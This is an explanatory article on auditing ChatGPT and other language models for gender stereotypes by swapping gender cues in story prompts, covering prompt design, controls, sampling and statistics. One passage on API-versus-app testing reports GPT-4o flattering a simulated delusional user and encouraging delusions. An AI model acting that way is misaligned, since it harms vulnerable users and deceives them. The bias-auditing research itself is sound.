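# Gender-swapped prompts as a test for stereotypes in stories written by ChatGPT and other language models

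## What a gender-swapped story audit compares

A gender-swapped story audit tests for gender stereotypes in the fiction that language models write. A language model is a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time; OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. In the simplest version, a researcher sends a model two requests many times each, "Write a bedtime story for my daughter" and "Write a bedtime story for my son", and compares the names, pronouns and descriptions in the two sets of stories. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, points out that short stories are now a common test case for audits of social bias, even among researchers with no particular interest in fiction.

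Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) introduce the daughter-and-son pair in *Once Upon a Bias* by observing that either word identifies the listener but doesn't indicate whether the child likes astronomy or looking after animals. So if stories for sons include more astronomy, the difference comes from the model or from chance.

Matched prompts are identical except for one gender term, called the gender cue. In Muthukumarana and colleagues' audit, the prompt opens with a narrator, such as a mother, telling a story to a daughter or a son. It then names the country the family descends from and asks for 100 to 200 words. An arm is all the stories that a model generates under one value of the cue, so this audit has a daughter arm and a son arm. The context is whatever stays the same between the arms, which here is the model, narrator and country. The researchers requested five stories,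 called replicates, from each exact prompt.

Next the researchers code the stories, which means turning them into numbers. A simple way is to count words from a lexicon, a fixed list of words in one category. The two categories that matter most in this work are agency (pursuing goals, asserting oneself) and communion (caring for other people and relating to them). Suppose the five daughter stories total 750 words and contain 24 words from the agency list, while the five son stories also total 750 words but contain 27. The rates are 32 and 36 per thousand words, so the rate ratio, son over daughter, is 1.125.

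That difference is only three words, so one unusually bold heroine in the daughter stories would eliminate it. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore pooled 6,367 contexts for their overall figures. The agency rates were 32.14 per thousand words for daughters and 34.88 for sons, a son-to-daughter ratio of about 1.09.

### Two distributions of stories

At each step in writing a story, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one, so the same prompt usually produces a different story each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a given temperature, a prompt fixes a probability distribution over all the stories the model could write. To test whether changing the gender cue changes this distribution, an audit compares multiple stories, or replicates, from each version of the prompt.

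Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, show how much two continuations of the same prompt can differ. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, an opening sentence from a book by Mahasweta Devi about a character called Douloti. Douloti is "he" in one continuation and "she" in another. A researcher who compared only those two texts would have found a gender difference that no gender cue in the prompt had caused.

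*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives an example of how often random variation can look like prejudice. When a user asks for "ECE" projects, ChatGPT sometimes suggests education projects and sometimes engineering ones. Suppose the two are equally likely whatever the user's gender. If someone draws one response for a woman and one for a man, there is a 25% chance that the woman gets education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. There is also a 25% chance of the reverse, so the differences cancel out over many pairs. A screenshot of one striking pair is therefore very weak evidence of bias.

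Researchers have several ways to compare two distributions once they have enough stories. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, varied a child's gender in requests for children's stories, along with 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes and three parent roles. That makes 972 contexts for each model and language, every one of them combined with every value of the gender cue. They then used two kinds of measure:

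- For direction, they took the logarithm of a category's frequency in the male arm divided by its frequency in the female arm. Zero means no difference, and a positive value means that the category is more common in stories with the male cue.
- For overall size, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the adjectives of the two arms. This number grows as the two sets of adjectives drift apart, in whatever direction.

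A gender difference near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model was successfully trained against stereotypes. The smallest model in that study, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no gender difference on any dimension, but Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its poor vocabulary, which led it to write generic stories for everybody.

### Protagonist, recipient and user

A story request involves up to three people whose gender a researcher can swap, and what an audit measures depends on whose gender it swaps.

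- The protagonist is the main character: "Write a story about a girl who finds a map", against the same request about a boy.
- The recipient is the person the story is for, as in the daughter-and-son pair.
- The user is the person who asks. Here the request can stay the same to the last letter while the name that the chatbot has on file changes from Melissa to Anthony.

A protagonist swap changes the main character's gender in the prompt, and the audit compares how the stories describe that character. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that appearance-related attributes rose by 55.26% when the prompt described the protagonist as a girl rather than a boy. Some differences are of no interest because they follow directly from the swap, such as more uses of "she" in a story about a girl, but the swap doesn't determine how much the story says about her hair.

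A recipient swap is less direct, since a father who asks for a bedtime story for his daughter may get one about a boy or a fox. Muthukumarana and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. It affects how their results can be interpreted, because their word counts cover the whole story and all its characters. If stories for sons contain more agency words, the model may be making the hero male more often and writing male heroes as bolder, or it may be writing bolder heroes of either gender when the listener is a boy. The total count is the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires coding the protagonist's gender.

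Of the three, the user's gender is the least directly connected to the story. Eloundou and colleagues changed only the user's name and compared ChatGPT's responses, for stories and for many other tasks. A stored name is a much weaker cue than the word "daughter" in the request, and there is no obvious reason why it should affect a story for someone else.

One prompt can carry more than one of these cues. For example, "I am the father telling a story to my daughter" gives both the user's gender and the recipient's. Comparing it with a prompt about a father and son changes only the recipient's gender. Comparing a mother and daughter with a father and son would change both genders, so a difference in the stories couldn't be attributed to either one.

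### Prompts that leave gender open

All three swaps make gender an input, whereas an open prompt lets the model choose the character's gender, making it the outcome. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) asked five models for simple children's stories, in one condition with no further instructions, and counted words that mark a character as male or female. The score was the male share of those words minus the female share, so zero means an even split. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 0.432, or roughly 72% male to 28% female. The smallest of the five models, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored −0.057, slightly more female than male.

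An open prompt has no second arm, so the researchers compared the results with a benchmark they chose, in this case an even split. An open prompt shows whom a model writes about when nobody specifies a gender, while matched prompts show how it writes about (or for) each gender when somebody does. A model could do badly on the first test and well on the second if it made nearly every hero a boy by default but gave heroines the same adventures when users asked for them.

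Masoudian and colleagues also ran the test with a trait in the prompt, such as caring or assertiveness, and checked whether the share of male words changed. This reverses the usual audit, which specifies a character's gender in the prompt and compares the traits in the resulting stories.

Lucy and Bamman gave GPT-3 prompts without gendered pronouns, and it often made the same character male in one story and female in another. They paired 7,334 of these stories, matching one with a male character to one with a female character from the same opening sentence. Female characters were more associated with topics such as family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sports and crime. These differences persisted in the paired stories.

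Lucy and Bamman's pairing removes the problem that books may introduce women and men with different kinds of sentence. But GPT-3 set the characters' genders as it wrote, possibly after it had already put a character in a kitchen or on a battlefield, so the plot may have shaped the choice of pronoun instead of following from it. Their pairs therefore show that GPT-3 links gender and topic, but not that the gender cue causes the difference. To show that, a researcher has to assign the gender before the model starts writing, as in a matched prompt.

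### Where the design comes from

Economists had used assigned cues for decades before anyone tried them on language models. Their early "audit studies" sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. Critics objected that two people are never identical in everything but race, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may influence its result. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by using fictitious résumés instead of actors. They randomly assigned the résumés White-sounding or African-American-sounding names and sent nearly 5,000 in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. Because the assignment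 was random, the gap must come from the names.

Their results also show how little we can learn from a single case. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Some 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the African-American-sounding ones, so a test of just one employer could have suggested bias in either direction or none.

In their hiring study, Bertrand and Mullainathan used names to hint at race, and some employers may have missed the hint. They dropped Maurice and Jerome after a street survey in Chicago because too few people read them as African-American names. In a story audit, "Emily" is also only a hint of gender, and it may suggest other things about the character. A story audit is easier to repeat, since a researcher can give the same model one request a thousand times, but its results are harder to measure because someone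 has to code the content of each story instead of recording whether an employer called back.

The vocabulary of "counterfactuals" in this field comes from research on automated decisions about people, such as insurance prices. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if its distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person with group membership A = a and other observed features X = x,

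P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′, where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction that the system would have made had the person belonged to a′. This is a demanding idea. In one of their examples, people of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars, so imagining a driver of another race means imagining that the car might have had another colour too. Everything that depends on the attribute has to change with it, and working out what does takes a causal model of society.

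Text is much easier to handle because a researcher can change one word and leave the rest alone. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, which they describe as the first systematic study of bias in open-ended text generation. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete phrases about occupation ("The woman worked as", "The man worked as") and about respect ("was known for", "was described as"). They collected 500 samples for each group in each context and scored them for "regard", meaning how well or badly a text makes the group look. GPT-2 produced more negative regard for women in the occupation phrases and for men in the respect phrases. The same swap gave opposite results in the two contexts, which is a good reason to keep the context fixed in each comparison and to test more than one.

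Two months later Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, joined the two lines of work. They take a prompt x, replace each gendered word with its counterpart to get a second prompt x̃, sample many continuations of both, and score how positive each continuation is on a scale from 0 to 1. That yields two distributions of scores, P(x) and P(x̃). The model counts as fair if

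W₁(P(x), P(x̃)) < ε

where ε is a tolerance that the researcher picks. W₁, the Wasserstein-1 distance, has a plain meaning here. Choose a cut-off between 0 and 1, find the share of continuations that score above it in each set, and take the difference between the shares, ignoring its sign; W₁ is the average of that difference over all cut-offs. For 1,000 continuations about an accountant and 1,000 about a baker, GPT-2 gave a distance of 0.13, with the baker getting the more cheerful texts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from the causal definition: their counterfactual concerns the language model and its input, and leaves out the society that produced the training text. A story audit makes the same simplification. It asks what the model does with the word "son", which is a smaller question than how a child's life would have gone as a boy.

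Sheng and colleagues counted any systematic difference in regard between groups as bias. Later audits code many more features, and for those it helps to distinguish between a difference, a stereotyped difference and a harmful difference. A feature differs if it occurs more often in one arm than in the other, by more than chance would explain. The difference is stereotyped if it matches a common belief about women and men. *Neutrality Bites* recounts an earlier finding of a difference in the opposite direction, in which ChatGPT stories put a surprising number of women into some male-dominated occupations. A difference is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off, for example by narrowing the roles that a girl meets in her bedtime stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues accept that counting words cannot establish harm without further evidence.

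## Writing prompts that differ only in gender

Two prompts that differ only in a name, such as "Write a story about Mary" and "Write a story about James", can differ in more than gender. Mary was a favourite among American parents in the early twentieth century, while James is still common among newborns. If the stories about Mary mention knitting more often, the model may be responding to the age her name suggests. Researchers therefore look for a gender cue that changes as little else as possible, and add comparisons to measure how much else it changes.

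### Choosing the gender cue

| Gender cue | Whose gender it usually gives | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| man / woman | protagonist | "Man" can also mean people in general, which "woman" can't |
| boy / girl | protagonist | Age, since English speakers call adult women "girls" more readily than they call adult men "boys" |
| he / she | protagonist | Very little, but in a prompt with two people it may be unclear whom the pronoun refers to |
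| son / daughter | recipient | Adds a family relationship, usually with a parent as the user |
| first names | any of the three | Age, class, ethnicity, nationality, and memories of famous people with that name |

Words that look like a pair often have different uses. To mother a child is to look after it, for instance, while to father a child is only to conceive it. A language model learns from how people use words, so it learns these differences. "Girl" and "boy" can also differ in the ages they suggest, and stating the age in both prompts ("a seven-year-old girl", "a seven-year-old boy") deals with that difference.

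First names carry the most extra information. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems with using them as a stand-in for gender or race. Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Some names change gender over the decades, and many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet. Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with names, but unacceptable to infer real people's gender from them. They call it "marginally acceptable" to use invented people to draw conclusions about gender bias, as a story audit with names does.

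Researchers often signal gender with a name because a label such as "I am a girl" can sound unnatural. Due, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested which careers ChatGPT suggests to children. They considered using that label but thought it looked staged and worried about ChatGPT's moderation filter. Instead, the child in the prompt gives a name and an age and asks for a list of ten things to become. For the English prompts, they used the ten most popular girls' names and the ten most popular boys' names from the year a child of that age would have been born. This matches the names by generation, but not by class or ethnicity.

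Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) chose names more strictly in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They used North Carolina voter records, accepted a name only if 90% of the people who had it belonged to the intended group, and controlled for age and race. They then used five names per group. Averaging over several names reduces the effect of an odd association with any one of them, but it doesn't help if all the girls' names share the same association.

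*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that models reacted more to the kind of cue than to the group it signalled. The study used 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. It signalled the user's race and gender through a name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation, and race also through dialect. It then measured how far each cue moved a model's answer to each question from its answer without any cue. The average correlation between these shifts was about 0.66 for different kinds of cue signalling the same racial group, compared with about 0.98 for the same kind of cue signalling Black and White users. The results for gender were similar.

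Weeber and colleagues reached a milder conclusion after comparing six cues on seven models. Answers under different cues correlated strongly, although the gaps between groups still depended on the cue and were larger with explicit labels than with subtler cues. The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, and a question with an obvious answer gets that answer under every cue, which raises the correlation. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue. Neither study tested fiction, but the result of a story audit that uses only names may likewise not hold for "daughter" and "son".

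### Writing and checking the template

The template, the part of the prompt that stays fixed, should resemble a request that people really make, because results from artificial tests may not carry over to real use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models' results on short tests of gender and occupation, such as continuing the words "accountant is", with their results on longer tasks that included bedtime stories. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the longer tasks. The paper's story template requested a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job. It ended with "Once upon a time" so that models would start the story straight away instead of chatting about bedtime stories.

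Every detail in a template narrows the range of stories, which can hide a gender difference. When Due and colleagues tried adding a favourite school subject to their prompt, the model gave a child who liked maths ten careers in maths.

The rest of the template also has to be free of gender cues. Weeber and colleagues used some posts from an internet forum whose members often give their age and gender in brackets, as in "(23F)", and had to delete these before adding their own cues. Some words also suggest a gender even though they sound neutral. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, had four models suggest names for people in various jobs and got few female names for actors. They think this may be because "actor" used to refer mainly to men.

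After filling in the template, the researcher has to read every version, because find-and-replace easily goes wrong. "Her" becomes "his" in "her brother" but "him" in "saw her". Replacing "she" with "they" also requires a second change to the prompt, from "was" to "were".

The gender cue can be stronger or weaker in other languages. In Due and colleagues' Hindi prompts, the pronouns changed along with the name, giving two gender cues instead of the one in English. Persian has no gendered pronouns, so a Persian audit has to indicate gender with nouns or names. A stronger cue may be the reason if a model shows a bigger gender gap in one language than in another.

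### Crossing gender with other factors

A single pair of prompts shows the effect of gender in one context. To cover more contexts, researchers usually combine every value of one factor with every value of the others, which is called a factorial design. Each combination is a cell. Suppose an audit of one model varies four things:

- the gender cue: daughter, son or child
- the narrator: mother or father
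- the setting: a forest or a space station
- the wording: two versions of the same request

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells. The model writes ten stories for each cell, or 240 in total, with 80 for each value of the gender cue. Each of the eight combinations of narrator, setting and wording appears with all three values of the gender cue, so the three groups of stories have the same mix of narrators, settings and wordings. The researcher can also compare the 120 stories for mothers with the 120 for fathers.

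A factorial design can also show that the gender gap depends on something else. Suppose the stories contain these numbers of agency words per thousand:

| Narrator | Daughter | Son | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 32 | 34 | 2 |
| Father | 32 | 38 | 6 |

The average gap is 4, but the gap is 6 when a father tells the story and 2 when a mother does. Statisticians call this an interaction. An audit that used only fathers or only mothers would have found just one of these gaps, and its result would have been correct for its own prompts.

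Due and colleagues' English test, for example, used two genders, two ages (10 and 15), ten names for each combination and eight repetitions of each prompt, which produced 320 lists of careers. ChatGPT suggested more careers in science, technology, engineering and maths to children with boys' names, and this gap didn't differ significantly between the two ages. The gap did differ significantly by age in the Catalan test, which used ages 12 and 16.

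Each added variable multiplies the number of stories needed. Crossing the 24 cells above with ten countries would make 240 cells. Muthukumarana and colleagues planned 67,200 stories to cover 16 models, 35 countries and 12 narrators, with only one wording and two arms, daughter and son. With half as many countries, they could have added a second wording for about the same number of stories and seen whether their result depends on the phrasing of the request.

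### Control arms

Comparing stories for daughters and sons can show that they differ, but not which of them departs from what the model writes by default. Adding a gender-neutral version of the prompt ("my child") helps to determine this. Suppose the agency rate is 32 for daughters and 36 for sons. If it is 36 for "my child", the word "daughter" lowers the rate, but if it is 32, the word "son" raises it.

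A neutral arm can also reveal a change that affects every gender equally. In an example from Weeber and colleagues, Gemma 3, a Google model, answered "yes" to a health question when the prompt included no information about the user. When the user's message included "I am" and a gender, the answer was "no" for women, men and non-binary people. Comparing only women with men would have shown no difference, even though mentioning gender had changed the answer.

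A neutral prompt can still produce stories that favor one gender. GPT-4o used far more male than female words in response to Masoudian and colleagues' open prompts, so many of its stories for "my child" may be about boys. The neutral arm would then resemble the son arm simply because both contain mostly male heroes, so the researcher has to code the protagonist's gender here too.

An audit that compares only women and men leaves out non-binary people, but a third set of prompts can include them. Names are a poor way to show that a character is non-binary. Weeber and colleagues chose names that women and men share, but labelled the group "unisex" because having such a name doesn't make a person non-binary. The pronoun "they" is ambiguous because it can also refer to several people. A phrase such as "my non-binary child" is clearer, but it draws more attention to gender than "my daughter" does.

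Another control is to swap a detail unrelated to gender, since any change to a prompt may alter the stories a little. A researcher can have the parent tell the story on a Tuesday or a Thursday, or replace one girl's name with another, and compute the same gap as for gender. If stories for daughters and sons differ by 4 agency words per thousand and stories told on Tuesdays and Thursdays differ by 3, the gender gap is barely larger than the gap from an irrelevant change. The detail should be one that the models don't associate with gender. The colour of a child's coat can be a poor choice, because when Kalhor and Bahrak requested names for characters who liked pink or purple, the models often gave almost all of them female names.

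### Recommendation letters with six prompts

An early experiment with ChatGPT shows how much the result can depend on the template. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, 2024) reports three preregistered studies of recommendation letters (the plans were put on public record in advance). In mid-2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, research assistants generated 1,400 letters in the ordinary chat window, logging in again for each one. The names were the 100 most popular men's names and the 100 most popular women's names in the United States over the past century.

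In the first study, every name went into three short prompts, which requested a letter for a research position, for an early career award and for a "kind colleague award". The second study used longer versions of all three, each exactly 17 words long. Kaplan then compared the frequency of words in 28 categories, expecting more agentic words (such as "excel" and "leader") for men and more communal words for women. For agentic words, the results were as follows:

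| Purpose of the letter | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Career award | more for men's names | more for women's names |
| Colleague award | more for men's names | more for women's names |

The longer award prompts reversed the gap. Kaplan suggests that length may be responsible, but the longer prompts also differed in content. They replaced the early career award with one for an "outstanding biological scientist" and described the colleague as "hardworking and compassionate" instead of kind. A factorial design that varied length and content separately could have shown which mattered.

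Some gaps were more stable. For five of the six prompts, letters for women's names contained more words about social relations, such as "family" and "friend". Even the short prompt about the research position produced significant differences in 14 of 27 comparisons, though Kaplan had expected that topic to be neutral.

The third study used only two names, Mary and James, with 100 letters each from the short career-award prompt. Mary's letters contained more agentic words than James's. In the first study, the same prompt had produced fewer agentic words for women's names as a group than for men's. Testing only Mary and James would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing all 200 names.

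Mary's letters also varied more from one to the next than James's in six categories, including agentic words, while James's varied more in one. Kaplan presents this as greater variance for female names, but the comparison uses only one name of each gender. When Kaplan split each name's letters into four batches of 25, the amount of variation also differed between batches, in four categories for Mary and in twelve categories and length for James. Gender can't explain those differences, since each name's batches all used the same prompt, so it may not explain the difference between Mary and James either.

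### Swapping only the pronoun

*Towards Evaluating Profession-based Gender Bias in ChatGPT* (Marin and Eger, 2024) changes only pronouns and uses no names. Its framework picks two jobs at random from a list of more than 900 and puts them in a short scene with a question, such as "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late. Who was late?" It then makes one version with "he" and another with "they". The expected answer is the nurse in every version, but ChatGPT answered "the nurse" for "she" and "the doctor" for "he". Marin and Eger call the three answers inconsistent if they aren't all the same.

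They wrote seven such templates and tested each with 1,000 pairs of jobs. GPT-3.5 was inconsistent in 15.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 9.9%, but the rates varied widely between templates. For a sentence about a birthday cake, GPT-4o was inconsistent in 0.1% of cases. Two other templates shared a sentence in which one person is angry with another about an unreturned book. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 0.4% of cases when asked who borrowed the book and in 50.3% when asked who owned it.

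Gender bias probably doesn't account for all of that last figure. GPT-4o named the wrong owner in 63% of its answers, so it seems to have often been guessing, and guesses will often differ across three versions of a question. Marin and Eger collected only one answer to each version. If they had also sent the "she" version three times, they would have known how much inconsistency to expect by chance. The "they" version is also ambiguous, since "they" could mean both people. Without that version, the figure falls to 30.8%.

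Marin and Eger also gave ChatGPT five open prompts, each the opening of a story about a character with a given job. For a private investigator, GPT-3.5 chose a female name in 80% of the stories that opened by introducing the protagonist, but in only 10% of those that opened on a Saturday evening. A Saturday evening has no obvious connection to gender, yet a researcher who had used only one of these openings would have called the model strongly biased in one direction or the other.

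### Rewording the request

Researchers knew before the release of ChatGPT that one template is not enough to test for bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier bias studies without changing their meaning, such as from "The situation makes him feel angry" to "He is feeling angry due to the situation". When they tested a program that rates how positive a sentence is, 13 of 40 reworded templates changed the result for gender bias. Nine gaps between the ratings of male and female sentences disappeared, three appeared and one reversed.

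In another of their tests, a model filled in the blank in sentences of the form "[person] is [trait]". It linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. That share rose to 67% with "was" in place of "is", and fell to 6% with "can be described as". *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reached a consistent conclusion using a wider set of models.

Those were small models by today's standards, but the problem persisted in larger ones. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that changing the prompt can change which model ranks as the most biased.

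Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined which features of a prompt's wording affect the results. They tested which pronouns six open models use for a person with a certain physical attribute, such as long hair. In a 2 × 2 design, they varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction or was a plain sentence to continue. To compare two prompts, they added up the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halved the total, which gives a score between 0 and 1. If the shares go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the score is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4.

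Mentioning gender gave scores of around 0.6 for most of the models, a very large shift, and instructions usually had a smaller effect. Both moved the models away from "he" and towards "they". Gao and Kreiss then added more explicit mentions of gender to two published bias tests, and the bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed. They think this is because texts that discuss gender use pronouns differently from other texts, and the models have learned both patterns. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models detect a test and behave better, and Gao and Kreiss think it is enough.

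The prompts in a story audit should therefore all mention gender equally openly. Replacing "my son" with "my non-binary child" changes the child's gender, but it also makes the prompt more about gender. "My male child" would be a closer match, though few parents would write it. An audit can include both "my son" and "my male child" and check whether the stories differ.

Natural wording may also shrink the gap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines the numbers a model computes internally while reading a prompt, and how clearly they separate prompts about different groups. The separation was roughly twice as large for matched prompts from templates as for more natural paraphrases. For gender in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. This doesn't establish whether gaps in the stories shrink by as much, but an effect measured with a single template is likely to be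 an overestimate.

Part of that drop may come from the paraphrasing, because a model that rewords two matched prompts can change them in different ways. In a story audit, it's safer to write the new wordings first and insert "daughter" and "son" afterwards. The researcher can then report the gender gap for each wording as well as the average.

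## Repeating the generations and separating gender from chance

Once the prompts are final, the researcher sends each one to the model many times. If the daughter and son requests are sent under different conditions, that alone may make the stories differ. Chance also produces differences between the two sets of stories, so the researcher needs to know how large those differences can be.

### One session for each story

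An audit should start a new session for every story, because a model's input includes any earlier requests and stories from the same session. With the first story in its input, the model may make the second one different. If the first request mentioned a daughter and the second a son, the input also shows which word changed.

In October 2023, one ChatGPT user compared the two methods by sending the one-word prompt "story" twenty times. The protagonist was named Elara in two of the ten stories from a single session and in five of the ten stories from separate sessions. The user had expected stories within one session to vary more.

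Twenty stories are too few to confirm the theory. If sessions made no difference and Elara simply turned up in seven of the twenty stories, randomly splitting them into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. The ten stories from the single session could also have influenced each other, so they count as only one example of a long session, and a proper test would need many. Still, the theory is plausible enough to justify using separate sessions, which take almost no extra effort.

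A new ChatGPT session can still include information about the user. The memory feature can store a user's name and other details for later chats, as Eloundou and colleagues describe, and custom instructions let users add a profile of themselves. Either could add a second gender cue to every prompt, so the researcher should switch both off.

### The ChatGPT app and the programming interface

Most audits use a computer program to send requests to a model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), not the ChatGPT app. With the API, researchers can often choose the temperature and write the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. In the app, OpenAI sets both, and users don't see the system prompt. The app may also search the web or send different requests to different versions of a model.

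In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps and to the matching APIs, five times each. They used a new chat for every question, turned off memory, turned off tools such as web search where they could, and submitted each question to the app and the API within seconds. Through the APIs, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average and repeated answers agreed more often. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse in the app (90.8% against 93.9%).

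Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding system prompts that people had circulated online brought the consistency of the answers closer to the app's, but left the gap in accuracy almost unchanged. Changing the temperature didn't help either. They couldn't verify that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, and a difference between the models may explain part of the gap.

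Longer conversations can differ even more between the API and the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in the app. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, with more harmful behaviour in the app.

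Neither study tested stories. A difference between the app and the API may affect daughter and son stories equally, which would leave the gender gap unchanged. But researchers can't assume that it does, so the results of an API audit apply only to the API until a smaller sample from the app gives the same result. Collecting that sample is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate 1,000 stories would take 20 hours.

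### Settings, dates and order

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because companies update models without changing their names. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. If an audit collected all its daughter stories in June and all its son stories in August, an update between the two could look like a gender effect. The simplest protection is to send all the requests in a single shuffled order, so that any change during the run affects both sets of stories about equally.

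The researcher should also record the most specific version name available. Muthukumarana and colleagues list the names they used for all 16 models. One of them, "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", includes a date, but "mistral-nemo:latest" may point to a different model next year.

Official guidance now covers much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to keep every input and output, along with:

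- the model version and the company that ran it
- the temperature and other settings, including how much the model reasons before answering
- the prompt templates and scoring rules
- the version of the computer code

The guide mostly concerns tests of what models can do. It explicitly leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, which include story audits, but its advice on records applies equally well to both.

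Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A low temperature makes stories more alike, but it also changes the behaviour under study. Suppose that a model would call the hero "brave" in 60% of son stories and 40% of daughter stories, and "kind" in the rest. At temperature zero it would choose the likelier word nearly every time, and the gap would grow from 20 points to almost 100. If the shares were 60% and 55%, the gap would disappear. According to the International Network's guide, answers can still vary at temperature zero because the way a company processes requests in batches can also affect them. An audit of ordinary use should keep the ordinary temperature and reduce noise by collecting more stories.

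### Refusals, length limits and retries

Some requests produce no usable story because the model may refuse, stop halfway or write far too much. Removing these outputs does little harm if they are equally common in both arms and otherwise resemble the rest, but it can create a gender gap if either condition fails.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories for daughters and 100 for sons, and 50 in each group involve a dangerous quest. A safety filter then blocks 20 of the quest stories for daughters and none for sons. Quests now make up 30 of the 80 remaining stories for daughters (37.5%) and 50 of the 100 for sons (50%). The filter caused this difference, but a researcher who looked only at the finished stories would attribute it to the model. The filter's unequal treatment of daughters and sons is worth reporting as a separate finding.

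One remedy is to report the number of missing stories in each arm and calculate the lowest and highest possible percentages of quests. If none of the 20 missing stories were quests, the daughter figure would be 30%, and if all of them were, it would be 50%. The figure for sons is also 50%, so the stories alone can't establish that the model wrote fewer quests for daughters.

Length limits can have a similar effect. If adventures tend to be longer and sons get more of them, a limit will cut off more stories about sons before the end, where the moral and the family reunion usually come. That would lower the number of family words for sons.

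Muthukumarana and colleagues accepted stories of 80 to 220 words. When a story fell outside that range, their program retried up to three times with a prompt that gave the previous length and requested 150 to 200 words. This keeps the stories comparable in length, but some of them come from a different prompt. If one arm needs more retries than the other, the prompts no longer match between arms. An audit can check for this by repeating the analysis with only the first attempts.

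The filters removed 4,327 of the 67,200 planned stories, or 6.4%. One rule rejected stories with typical refusals near the beginning or certain AI-related disclaimers anywhere in the text. A rule like this could also remove a story in which a friendly robot explains that it is an AI, and robots may well be more common in stories for one gender. Reading a sample of the rejected stories from each arm would reveal such mistakes.

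### How large a difference can chance produce?

Suppose that an audit uses one pair of prompts and collects 50 stories for each. The word "brave" appears in 30 of the son stories and 20 of the daughter stories, so the shares are 0.60 and 0.40 and the difference is 0.20. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated the audit, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.098

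Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.39. If the researcher repeated the whole audit many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The interval here barely excludes zero. The true difference could be too small for readers to notice, or about twice the observed one.

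This calculation counts stories that contain "brave", not uses of the word, because uses within the same story are not independent. One story about Brave Sir Benjamin could use it fifteen times.

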